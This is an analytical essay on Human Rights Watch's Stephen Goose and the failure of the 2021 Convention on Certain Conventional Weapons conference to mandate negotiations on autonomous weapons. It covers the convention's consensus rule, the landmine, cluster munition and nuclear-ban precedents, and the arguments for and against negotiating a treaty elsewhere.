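# Stephen Goose's verdict on the failed 2021 weapons conference and the search for another route to an autonomous weapons treaty

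## The convention, its consensus rule and the two earlier treaties made outside it

In December 2021 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike, met in Geneva but did not agree to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Stephen Goose, who then ran the arms division of the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, concluded that countries would have to pursue a treaty by another route. Governments had done so twice before, writing their own treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after failing to get bans through the CCW. Goose had worked on both treaties.

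An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets based on sensor data. Human Rights Watch (2021) distinguishes these systems from other weapons because sensor processing, rather than a human, selects the target. Campaigners call them "killer robots" and want the law to require meaningful human control, a degree of human judgement over the use of force. They would prohibit systems that by their nature operate without it, along with any autonomous system that targets people, and regulate the rest.

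### How the CCW works

The CCW came out of a UN conference held in Geneva in 1979 and 1980. Eighty-five states took part, according to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980), and on 10 October 1980 they adopted a main treaty and three protocols. The main treaty mostly covers procedures such as joining, amending and leaving. The restrictions are in the protocols, each a separate binding agreement on one kind of weapon. The original three cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons, and the parties have since added two more. In July 2023 UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 126 parties to the CCW but only 97 to the newest protocol, because each state chooses which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two on joining.

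Article 8 of the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, in the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 edition, governs new protocols. Any party may propose one to the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, who passes the proposal to the other parties. If a majority of them, and at least eighteen, agree, the Secretary-General must call a conference open to every state. That conference may adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and the protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it. Review Conferences may also take up such proposals. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, but because the CCW operates by consensus, one government can block its adoption.

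The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years to review the treaty and decide what to work on next. The first took place in 1995 and 1996, and the sixth in December 2021. The parties also meet annually and can refer a subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the GGE on autonomous weapons is a meeting of governments, open to all the parties. The Fifth Review Conference set it up in 2016, and it began work in 2017. Under the mandate in a United Nations (2025) document, it must reach its results by consensus. The parties have fought over whether to grant a negotiating mandate, which instructs a group to draft a binding agreement, whereas a mandate to consider options only lets it discuss them.

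### Where the consensus rule comes from

Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that consensus exists when no state formally objects, and that asking for a vote counts as objecting. A government can therefore dislike a text, put its complaints on the record and still allow it to be adopted. At the 2006 Review Conference, according to the United Nations record, one delegation declined to join the consensus on explosive remnants of war because it found the text too weak on humanitarian grounds, but it did not oppose the decision.

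The word "consensus" does not appear in Article 8 of the CCW or in the rules of procedure. Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) requires the conference to take decisions in accordance with Article 8, which refers back to how states adopted the convention itself. Whether consensus is a rule therefore depends on what happened in 1980. States adopted the convention without a vote, but Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, writes that they did so because they could not agree on how to vote.

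UN lawyers considered the question in 1995. According to Rosert's summary, they held that a procedure resulting from a non-decision set no rule for the future, and that the conference could choose a different one. The parties did not do so. In 2001 the president of the Second Review Conference read out a statement, now in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), affirming that the parties had "proceeded on the basis of consensus" in all their dealings under the convention and had never voted.

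The consensus rule comes mostly from practice, backed by an ambiguous clause. The clause supports the rule more strongly for adopting a protocol than for lesser decisions, such as setting a mandate, where the rule rests on practice alone. Rosert thinks the parties could switch to two-thirds voting, and that a majority of them would form a quorum for making the change. This argument seems too hasty, because a quorum sets how many states must be present and leaves open how many must agree. A state that values its veto would presumably insist that giving it up also requires consensus.

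One objection can block a protocol or the mandate to negotiate one, and it can also prevent a meeting from being held formally. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Russia refused to adopt the GGE's agenda in March 2022, saying that its representatives could not travel to Geneva after the invasion of Ukraine. The group lost two of its five days to the dispute and spent the other three in informal sessions. Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if the parties restricted observers, so the whole meeting was held informally.

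There are still serious arguments for the consensus rule. Ebo and Prizeman credit it with making it easier for militarily significant states to take part in the CCW, even though it has slowed the work. Rosert, who wants to replace the rule, grants that states are more likely to comply with norms that all of them have accepted. Ebo and Prizeman also observe that in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body, other states can hide behind the one that breaks consensus, so counting objectors may understate the opposition.

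### Goose and the two protocols the CCW did adopt

Goose joined Human Rights Watch in 1993, after working as a US congressional staffer and as a researcher at the Center for Defense Information. He headed the Arms Division from 2002 until April 2024. From 1997 to 2024 he also chaired the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition co-founded by Human Rights Watch that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. In 2012 he and Human Rights Watch co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, though an older HuffPost biography puts this in 2013. The other dates come from *Stephen Goose*, a Human Rights Watch staff profile written after April 2024, which lists him as arms campaigns director of the Crisis, Conflict, and Arms Division.

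His employer also credits him with a central part in both protocols added to the CCW since 1980. States adopted the first, on blinding lasers, in Vienna on 13 October 1995. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and UNODA cites it as an example of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. That makes it an obvious model for people worried about autonomous weapons. But states were able to adopt it by consensus because the United States dropped its opposition. In January 1995 a State Department lawyer, Michael Matheson, was still setting out the American case against a ban. Arkin reported in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* that, within nine months, top decision-makers in the Clinton administration had intervened to reverse a 22-year-old policy, and the United States had joined 43 other nations in approving the ban.

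The other protocol covers explosive remnants of war, the shells, bombs and abandoned munitions that go on killing people after the fighting ends. The Second Review Conference referred the subject to government experts in December 2001, and the parties adopted the protocol in November 2003. The ICRC describes it as the first multilateral agreement on the problem. Rosert is more critical because, in her reading, it leaves clearing the munitions to the countries where they lie and not to whoever fired them.

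### Landmines and the Ottawa Process

At the First Review Conference, the parties found antipersonnel landmines harder to agree on than lasers. By then the UN refugee agency, UNICEF, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC were all calling for a total ban. The parties could not finish the subject in Vienna, so they resumed in Geneva, where they adopted an amended landmines protocol on 3 May 1996. It still allowed antipersonnel mines, but it banned those that detectors cannot find and required those outside fenced, monitored and marked areas to destroy or deactivate themselves.

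Human Rights Watch, which belonged to the landmine campaign, gives the most detailed account of what came next, and Goose was one of the editors of *An Agenda for Action*. From 3 to 5 October 1996, 75 states met in Ottawa. Only governments that had endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban could take part. At the close, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, challenged them to return at the end of 1997 and sign a treaty.

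Conferences followed in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels between February and June 1997. The organisers then screened participants a second time. To take full part in the final negotiations, in Oslo from 1 to 18 September, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to negotiate a treaty by the end of the year. Other governments, UN agencies, the ICRC and the campaigners could attend as observers.

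Some 120 states negotiated in Oslo. A two-thirds majority could make substantive changes to the draft, a rule taken from the conference behind the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions. The states never needed that rule. They adopted the Mine Ban Treaty without a vote on 18 September 1997, and 121 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, fourteen months after Axworthy's challenge. The treaty bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines, and gives each party four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its mined land. The United States took part in the process and sought changes, including a geographic exception, that the campaigners lobbied against. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaty.

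### Cluster munitions and the Oslo Process

A cluster munition scatters many bomblets over a wide area, and some fail to explode and remain on the ground like mines. Israel used the weapon widely in Lebanon in 2006, a few months before the CCW's Third Review Conference opened in Geneva on 7 November. Six states proposed that the parties negotiate a protocol on cluster munitions.

Goose (2006), in *Opening Remarks at Cluster Munition Coalition Press Conference, CCW Third Review Conference*, assessed the conference on its last day, 17 November. Most of his remarks could also apply to the 2021 conference. Support for negotiations had grown during the meeting from six states to 27, with three more speaking in favour, but "the tyranny of consensus" had doomed the proposal. He named China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as its most notable opponents. The parties had agreed only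 to another year of talks on explosive remnants, with a focus on cluster munitions, and he expected the issue to "sink into the quagmire that is the CCW". Five years of talks on antivehicle mines had already produced no agreement.

The numbers support Goose's case less strongly than his rhetoric suggests. Thirty states was well short of a majority, since 65 parties had attended the conference as far back as 2001. A vote might therefore not have carried the proposal either, though many of the silent states were probably undecided rather than hostile.

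Goose also welcomed an announcement from the evening before, when Norway's foreign minister said that Norway was prepared to lead a process outside the CCW. Goose called this a watershed, said he was confident the process would produce a treaty, and hoped it would do so quickly.

The cluster munitions treaty took eighteen months. In February 2007, at a first conference in Oslo, 46 states endorsed a declaration that set the end of 2008 as the deadline for a treaty. Larger conferences followed in Lima in May, Vienna in December and Wellington in February 2008. Norway led the process with a small core group (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru), which wrote the draft itself and incorporated suggestions after each conference. This avoided the usual UN draft, which keeps every rival wording in brackets. As in the Ottawa Process, states had to commit themselves before they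 could negotiate. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008) provided for full participation by states that had subscribed to the Wellington declaration, and for observer seats for the other states Ireland had invited.

The Dublin conference ran from 19 to 30 May 2008. A two-thirds majority of the states present could decide matters of substance, and the president could put the whole treaty to a vote. Again no vote was needed, and the 107 participating states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions by acclamation on the last day. Human Rights Watch counted more than half of the world's stockpilers of the weapon, and two-thirds of its producers and users, as having taken part in the process, though China, Russia and the United States stayed out. In late 2022, before later withdrawals, it counted 110 parties to this treaty and 164 to the Mine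 Ban Treaty.

In November 2011 the next CCW Review Conference considered a cluster munitions protocol that the United States supported. Kimball reported in *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* that the delegations again failed to agree. This time the consensus rule helped the campaigners, because the protocol would have legitimised weapons that the 2008 convention bans.

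### Autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2020

The CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in informal meetings in 2014 and moved the talks to the GGE in 2017. By the end of 2019 the group had adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the existing law of war applies to such weapons. Meanwhile some governments were growing more favourable to the technology. The United States submitted a paper on its humanitarian benefits in 2018, and Russia submitted one on its military potential in March 2019. In June 2019 the chair of the talks circulated draft recommendations for the group to work towards a "framework" for two more years, with no mention of a legally binding instrument. Goose's colleague Mary Wareham responded for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 112 organisations. In *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, she still asked for a CCW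 protocol first, but warned that if the parties would not negotiate one, the states that wanted a treaty would "move down another path" together with the campaign. The parties did not open negotiations, and by early 2021 Rosert thought a non-binding political declaration was the most anyone could hope for inside the CCW.

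## The December 2021 conference and what Goose said about it

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2021, and the parties expected the group to send the Sixth Review Conference recommendations on what to do next. The group met for 20 days between August and December, more than in any earlier year, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Support grew for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, and most delegations seemed ready to prohibit those that nobody could use lawfully. Delegations still disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier.

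### The experts' meeting, 2 to 8 December

The Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, who chaired the GGE, had drafted a report proposing that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration recording the group's progress and give the GGE a new mandate for 2022. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) gives the mandate's wording as "negotiate an instrument". The draft left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The United States complained that the phrase leaned towards a treaty, while Brazil, Chile, Mexico and the African Group wanted a mandate to negotiate one outright.

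In a press release of 20 December, Human Rights Watch (2021) said a majority of countries wanted a treaty. It listed 40 that had called for new law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons, though it counted China only for a ban on their use. Forty is less than a third of the CCW's 125 parties at the time, so the claim of a majority depends on dozens of other countries that had endorsed the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing states. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails as a handful of states* puts the total at 68, a little over half if all of them were parties. That is far more than the thirty or so that had backed talks on cluster munitions in 2006. Sixty-eight votes might have secured a negotiating mandate in 2021 under a simple majority rule, but would have fallen short of two-thirds.

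On the first day, Josh Dorosin, a US official, told the meeting that the best way to make progress was "a non-binding code of conduct", which he said would promote responsible behaviour and compliance with international law, according to SpaceDaily's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The United States wanted the parties to spend two years considering the code, but few of them supported the idea. Portugal suggested a compendium of the existing humanitarian law that applies to autonomous weapons, but Palestine, the Philippines and others worried that this would give the impression that existing law was enough.

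Russia considered existing law sufficient and opposed any new rules, although it would accept a non-binding manual or compendium. The United States took a less absolute position. Along with several other military powers, it warned against regulating too early, since autonomous weapons might be more accurate and keep soldiers out of danger. Bruun reports that France, Japan, Russia and the United States also argued that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks to machines could improve compliance. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC replied that complying with the law requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to a machine. Better sensors and more testing could in principle settle the dispute about accuracy, but the dispute about judgement would remain because it concerns who may decide to use force, however well the machine performs.

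There was also a simpler military reason. NATO official David van Weel, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Countries Take Small Steps Toward Limiting Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, pointed out that a country attacked by a swarm of drones would need AI to defend itself.

On 6 December, while the experts were still meeting, Goose gave an interview to the American news programme Democracy Now!. He objected that a code of conduct "presupposes that indeed you will pursue these weapons" and leaves only the question of how well to regulate them. He expected that approach to spread the weapons around the world. He thought the United States wanted to protect its ability to produce them, and said it was perhaps at the top of a list of "problem countries" that also included Russia, Israel, South Korea and India.

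Goose's objection depends partly on timing. He maintained that systems that remove the human altogether did not yet exist, so governments could still choose whether to build them. But Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) notes that a UN panel had reported in March that the first autonomous drone attack might already have happened in Libya. If it had, a code of conduct would look less like a decision to create the weapons, but it would still permit them, which was Goose's larger complaint.

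When the session ended on 8 December, the experts had agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that they had considered different proposals and reached no consensus. Pecsteen had to turn the material for the political declaration into a chairperson's summary, which carried less weight. The group recommended no mandate.

### The Review Conference, 13 to 17 December

The Review Conference opened in Geneva the following Monday under the French ambassador Yann Hwang, but a few governments may already have settled the outcome. In *Article 36 Podcast episode 8* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2022), Richard Moyes, who followed the meetings for the campaign group Article 36, said that a small group of states "stitched up" the result at a private meeting over the weekend. Bruun gives a more favourable account, crediting informal consultations and political will with producing a compromise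 after the GGE had failed.

On the opening day, 13 December, Goose told Euronews that the CCW had made "very little progress" since 2014, largely because of "holdouts" opposed to a legally binding instrument. But he said the CCW was "not the only avenue", since countries had gone outside the UN to ban landmines and cluster munitions and could do the same for killer robots.

Goose was still describing an option, but his organisation went further the next day. In Human Rights Watch's *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference* (2021), his colleague Gerry Simpson told the parties that the "consensus-based CCW" had repeatedly proved incapable of taking the issue forward and that it was time to move on. He also urged them not to renew the old mandate and meet for two weeks or less in 2022, which he called "wholly inadequate".

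The parties agreed to something close to that. On 16 December they discussed the compromise text, which Acheson (2021) reproduces in full in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*. They adopted the mandate the next day. The GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It could draw on "the example of existing protocols within the Convention" and look at "other options related to the normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons. It would meet for ten days in 2022, finances permitting, which was half as many as in 2021. Most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

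Pecsteen's verb, "negotiate", was gone, and "measures" had replaced "instrument". A measure could be a treaty, a code of conduct or a list of good practices. Supporters of a treaty kept the reference to existing protocols, so they could still propose a new one. Russia also made a small concession, since it had wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

Kahn (2021) reports in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* that the American delegate called the result "a dream mandate" for every country because it ruled nothing out. The US delegates also offered a more serious defence, arguing that disappointment is not failure and that multilateralism means recognising differences and continuing to work until everyone can agree. Elisabeth Braw of the American Enterprise Institute thought that simply having the conversation might be progress.

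Austria disagreed, saying that "the logic of something being better than nothing is not very convincing" on such an urgent issue. Palestine added that postponing action is not neutral, because it gives developers time to work before any rules exist. The 2021 talks had brought many delegations closer to one another, but the states withholding consent had hardly moved on binding rules, which weakened the case for more talks.

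Even so, not all the frustrated states were ready to move the talks out of the CCW. On the closing day Switzerland read a statement for 16 of them, including Germany, Italy and Norway as well as Austria and Mexico. They warned against abusing consensus and asked states to invoke it "responsibly and seldom" (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2021). But they also acknowledged that states might not yet agree on which weapons to regulate or how, and they still wanted to show that "the CCW can deliver". Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, reports that Brazil, Chile and Mexico went further in a separate joint statement, saying explicitly that they were willing to consider a path outside the CCW.

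### Who blocked the negotiations

The parties did not vote, so there is no voting record of the opponents, and published accounts differ on who they were. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. After the experts' meeting, Stop Killer Robots had named the United Kingdom along with Russia, the United States and India, but not Israel. Kahn names all five of these countries. Al Arabiya's sources mentioned Russia, India and the United States, while The Japan Times (2021) listed Japan first, then the United States "and other countries".

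The lists differ partly because a state could oppose a treaty without obstructing the meeting. Bruun identifies ten states that warned, in varying degrees, against premature regulation: Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. But she reports that many delegations saw Russia in particular as a significant obstacle to progress at the GGE's last session. The United States opposed a commitment to a treaty and promoted its code of conduct instead. Russia rejected Pecsteen's proposal altogether and, according to Acheson, objected at the Review Conference even to a mention of the chair's summary.

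The four states on Human Rights Watch's list were major opponents of binding rules, but they were not equally responsible for the outcome, because Russia did much more than the others to prevent lesser results as well. Even so, a more cooperative Russia would probably not have been enough to secure a negotiating mandate, because the United States did not want one either.

### Goose's verdict and the incendiary weapons dispute

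In the Human Rights Watch press release of 20 December, Goose called the lack of a substantive outcome "a wholly inadequate response", a phrase Simpson had used before the outcome was known. He said the talks' failure to recommend a path forward showed that "countries need to pursue a different avenue to prohibit these weapons systems", and added, "The world can't wait." A week earlier he had told Euronews only that countries could go elsewhere. The conference probably confirmed his view more than it changed it, since his organisation had already told the parties it was time to move on.

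In the release's text surrounding Goose's quotations, Human Rights Watch wrote that four countries and a handful of others could prevent agreement because the CCW operates by consensus, and that states could adopt a treaty through an independent process, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions. In the quotations, Goose does not mention the consensus rule or specify the "different avenue". He presumably agreed with his employer on both points, since he had complained about the "tyranny of consensus" in 2006 and had cited the two treaties on 13 December.

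The quoted argument for leaving the CCW depends on the claim that its consensus procedure allows a few objectors to decide for everybody. Without that claim, a failed negotiation may show only that governments disagree, and they could take the same disagreement to another forum.

Goose's second piece of evidence concerned Protocol III, the CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons. Human Rights Watch saw two loopholes in it. The protocol covers only munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, which leaves out many that contain white phosphorus and cause equally severe burns. It also has weaker rules for incendiary weapons launched from the ground than for those dropped from the air. The Fifth Review Conference, in 2016, put the protocol on the agenda of future meetings, but two years later a small number of states had it removed.

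In December 2021 about 20 countries wanted time set aside to discuss the protocol, and Ireland proposed informal consultations during 2022. Russia and Cuba blocked the proposal, but the conference agreed to condemn the use of incendiary weapons against civilians. In a 21 December commentary, Human Rights Watch (2021) quoted Ireland's complaint that the consensus rule had given "the power of veto to a small number of states". Goose said the veto by Russia and Cuba "further shows the CCW's inability to tackle humanitarian concerns", let alone keep its existing protocols effective.

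The dispute supports his case because it differed so much from the one over autonomous weapons. Incendiary weapons are an old technology that the CCW already regulates, and Ireland was asking only for conversations. Cuba was one of the 40 countries that Human Rights Watch listed as calling for new law on autonomous weapons. A wish to protect military AI programmes therefore cannot explain its veto, but it could block the talks because the rules let any party stop any discussion.

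Another possible explanation for the trouble is Russia's conduct that year. Moyes said that Russia had objected "across the board" and had stripped established language on a whole range of weapons from the conference's texts. But Protocol III had come off the agenda three years earlier, so the problem was not new, and the consensus rule gave Russia's objections their force. It is less clear what would have happened under a different rule. Only about 20 countries had asked for the discussions, so a majority vote might not have produced them either. In November 2022, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC) again asked the parties for informal consultations. They also urged states to hold discussions outside the CCW, particularly if a party blocked the request (Human Rights Watch and IHRC 2022).

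Goose ended by predicting, in the same release, that "public revulsion" at autonomous weapons and at what he called digital dehumanization would "ultimately drive forward an international treaty". He gave no date. The petition that campaigners had handed to Hwang during the conference had just over 17,000 signatures, a modest number for a worldwide campaign. Braw speculated that American politicians might feel enough public pressure to join treaty negotiations only after a mishap as serious as "the loss of life on our own side".

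## The case for negotiating elsewhere, and the objections to it

Goose said in December 2021 that countries needed a different avenue, but he did not say which. Two papers by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic give the detail. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, published on 1 December 2021, recommended leaving the CCW only if the Review Conference refused a negotiating mandate. The conference refused one, and *An Agenda for Action*, published in November 2022, made the recommendation unconditional. Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher in Goose's division who also taught at the clinic, wrote the second paper with the help of seven students. Goose edited it with Wareham and presumably agreed with it, but the detailed case is Docherty's and the clinic's.

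### Three decisions, each open to a veto

Human Rights Watch explained in 2021 that a protocol on autonomous weapons would need consensus three times. The GGE would first have to recommend a negotiating mandate, the Review Conference would have to adopt it, and the parties would then have to negotiate and adopt the protocol.

The first two decisions are less of an obstacle than they look. The Review Conference could grant a mandate without the GGE's recommendation, as the paper itself points out, and under Article 8 a majority of the parties can have a conference called on a proposed protocol. But the parties cannot bypass the last decision.

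The argument also assumes that the states developing the weapons will keep refusing. States can change their positions, as the United States had done on blinding lasers. But in autumn 2021 Russia was already proposing that the GGE just continue its talks until the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, and by the following summer there was little sign of a change like the American one.

The GGE met again from 25 to 29 July 2022, and the delegations agreed on much of the substance. Eight states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft protocol. Seven European states, including France, Germany and Norway, proposed banning systems that operate completely outside human control and regulating the rest. Russia praised the weapons' advantages and argued that, unlike soldiers, they cannot panic, to which Cuba replied that a tendency to panic might be a good thing.

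Brazil's ambassador, who chaired the session, drafted a short set of substantive points for the group to adopt. Moyes (2022) wrote in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* that Russia "effectively vetoed any progress". Russia argued at length over how to record the informal sessions held in March. Russia and India also tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report, but the chair let them speak. The group recommended renewing its mandate almost unchanged and could not agree whether to meet for ten days or twenty in 2023. Moyes asked whether it was worth spending over $300,000 on meetings if the group could agree only that they had taken place.

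The session strengthened the case for leaving because Russia was now obstructing much more than a treaty. It offers less evidence about the other military powers. The United States supported Germany's proposal for twenty days and defended the campaigners' right to speak, but it still opposed a binding agreement.

Human Rights Watch also argues that consensus weakens the agreements it produces, since the parties can agree only to what the most reluctant among them will accept. Axworthy, who launched the Ottawa Process, complained that the CCW's landmine talks had been "held hostage to the position of the most recalcitrant members". In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Emerging Challenges to the Convention on Cluster Munitions intersessional meeting* (2025), Mark Hiznay similarly said that key provisions of the protocol on explosive remnants contain so many qualifiers that states could consider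 them voluntary. Docherty adds that the veto favours powerful states, because a small state that uses it risks alienating its allies. Small states do sometimes use it, as Cuba did over incendiary weapons, but Cuba had Russia's support.

It is harder to show that voting makes treaties stronger, because the landmine and cluster munition conferences never used their voting rules. Docherty thinks the possibility of a vote encouraged compromise, and it may have. But the organisers had also screened the participants, and governments that have all promised a ban will probably write a strong one under almost any rule.

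### The nuclear weapons ban and the choice of forum

Voting decided the outcome in one of the papers' three precedents, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. That treaty came out of frustration with the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose review conferences also rely on consensus. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear weapons do to people, and 127 states signed a pledge to work towards prohibiting them. After the 2015 review conference ended without an agreed declaration, 138 members of the UN General Assembly voted to set up a working group, which recommended negotiating a treaty.

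In December 2016 the Assembly called those negotiations by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. The others met in New York for four weeks between March and July 2017 and adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1 (the Netherlands), with 1 abstention.

Under the CCW's consensus practice, any of the 35 states that opposed negotiating the nuclear ban could have blocked the talks from starting, and the Dutch objection alone would have stopped the finished treaty. The precedent shows that states can write a disarmament treaty without the countries that own the weapons, but it offers much less evidence that such a treaty restrains those countries. By October 2022 the nuclear ban had 68 parties, none of which had nuclear weapons.

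Human Rights Watch compared this route with the stand-alone processes that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. The table adds the CCW.

| | CCW | Stand-alone process | UN General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Consensus | Two-thirds majority on substance, never used | Two-thirds majority on substance, used in 2017 |
| Participants | CCW parties | States that commit to the goal, with others observing | All UN members |
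| Speed | No deadline, talks since 2014 | Under a year for landmines, 15 months for cluster munitions | Seven months of negotiations after years of preparation |
| Authority | An established UN forum | Depends on how many states join | Carries UN authority, so opponents find it harder to dismiss |
| Campaigners | Observers, whose right to comment Russia and India challenged in 2022 | Almost on a par with states | Admitted to plenary sessions but not to closed drafting |

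In 2021 the organisation leaned towards a stand-alone process as possibly the "most inclusive and efficient alternative". A year later Docherty recommended either a stand-alone process or one in the General Assembly, provided it had a common purpose, majority voting, a deadline and wide participation. She acknowledged that closed drafting sessions had been a serious drawback of the General Assembly's nuclear negotiations.

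The organisers of a stand-alone process can screen out opponents, but the General Assembly has to admit all its members, so a state that opposes the whole project can argue for weaker wording and vote. Under the two-thirds rule, though, opponents would need more than a third of the votes to defeat a text. The ten states that warned against early regulation in 2021 would fall far short of that on their own.

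The three precedents are a poor guide to the odds because all of them ended in a treaty, and the papers do not examine a comparable attempt that collapsed. Landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons had also harmed large numbers of people before states banned them. Hiznay said that the evidence for the cluster munitions treaty came from findings in the field, including the deaths of children from unexploded American bomblets in Kosovo. In 2022, campaigners against autonomous weapons had no comparable record of victims.

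### The case for staying in the CCW

Many governments that wanted rules on autonomous weapons still preferred to negotiate them in Geneva. By Moyes's account, Norway, the Netherlands, Germany and others called the CCW the only "appropriate forum". In July 2022 they and four other states urged the chair to write that view into the group's report, though the United States did not support the wording. Moyes, who was campaigning for a treaty, accused these governments' diplomats of tying themselves to less progressive partners "in order to justify standing still".

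They had a better reason for their position than Moyes allowed. As Human Rights Watch acknowledges, supporters of the CCW value it because all the major military powers can take part, and those powers are the most likely to build advanced autonomous weapons. A rule those powers accepted would cover far more of the relevant weapons than one they ignored. Norway's view is especially notable because it had led the cluster munitions process outside the CCW. It clearly had no objection in principle to bypassing the consensus rule, so it presumably thought this case was different.

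Docherty replies that the parties themselves, in their 2019 guiding principles, called the CCW "an appropriate framework", which implies that there are others. This answers the claim that the CCW is the only appropriate framework, but not the objection about who takes part. Her stronger reply is that an outside process would be open to every state, and that many stockpilers of cluster munitions joined the Oslo Process. Some makers of autonomous weapons might also join, since France and Germany had already proposed banning the most extreme systems. However, they made that proposal inside the CCW, and it did not commit them to joining talks elsewhere.

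Some governments also told Human Rights Watch privately that leaving the CCW might look like bad faith after they had spent years asking it to act. In March 2022 the group received three new proposals: a set of principles and good practices from six states led by the United States, a British plan for a manual on existing law, and a plan for a protocol. Docherty answers that the first two would not bind anyone and might legitimise the weapons, while the third had no realistic chance. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams (2022), she adapted the other side's phrase to call for "a more appropriate forum".

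Docherty responds to the worry that a treaty made outside the UN would lack legitimacy by pointing out that the UN Secretary-General is the depositary of both the landmine and the cluster munition treaties. She also notes that in 2022 the landmine ban had more parties than the CCW, and the cluster munitions treaty had about as many as the CCW's individual protocols, which ranged from 96 to 119. These membership figures are a fairly good answer to the objection, but they don't reflect how many weapons each state has.

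The blinding lasers protocol is a more awkward precedent for the two papers. Human Rights Watch cites it to show that states can ban a weapon while disagreeing over whether existing law already covers it, as they did over autonomous weapons in 2021. But states agreed to the laser ban by consensus within the CCW, before the weapon had caused large-scale harm. None of the outside processes banned a weapon that early. The two cases differ in their holdouts, since no major army depended on blinding lasers in 1995, whereas several were investing in autonomy by 2022.

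Other governments think the CCW balances humanitarian concerns with military security, and fear that an outside process would neglect security. Docherty replies that autonomous weapons themselves threaten security, because they could start an arms race, spread to armed groups and make conflicts escalate faster. That is true, but a government that expects an attack mainly wants to know whether the treaty will leave it weaker than a neighbour that has not signed. Since 2022 several governments have left the treaties that Docherty used as models because they concluded that membership put them at this disadvantage.

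### What happened to the landmine and cluster munition treaties

Critics of negotiating elsewhere say that a treaty without the major military powers binds only the states that choose to join. Docherty argues that a treaty can stigmatize a weapon and so influence states that never joined. She reported that no member of the cluster munitions treaty was known to have used the weapon since 2008, that members had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks, and that many of the 47 non-members with stocks were phasing them out. In 2021 Human Rights Watch gave the United States as its main example of this influence, since the country had carried out only one cluster munition strike after states adopted the treaty.

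This example soon became much less persuasive. On 7 July 2023 the United States announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine. JURIST's *US to provide Ukraine with cluster munitions, despite HRW urging otherwise* (2023) reports that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the government had delayed the decision for as long as it could, but that the harm from a continued Russian offensive outweighed the risk. The Independent reported that the transfers involved thousands of artillery rounds. The delay suggests that the stigma had some influence in Washington, and supplying a weapon is different from firing it. But the treaty also bans transfers, and the United States went ahead with them once the war had made the weapon useful enough.

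Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the cluster munitions treaty on 18 July 2024, by 103 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, made almost exactly the critics' objection when he said, "Such conventions are significant when all countries adhere to them", as reported in Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. Russia had never joined and was using the weapon extensively in Ukraine. Lithuania's exit took effect on 6 March 2025. Space War reported that the ICRC called it unprecedented because no state had ever withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty.

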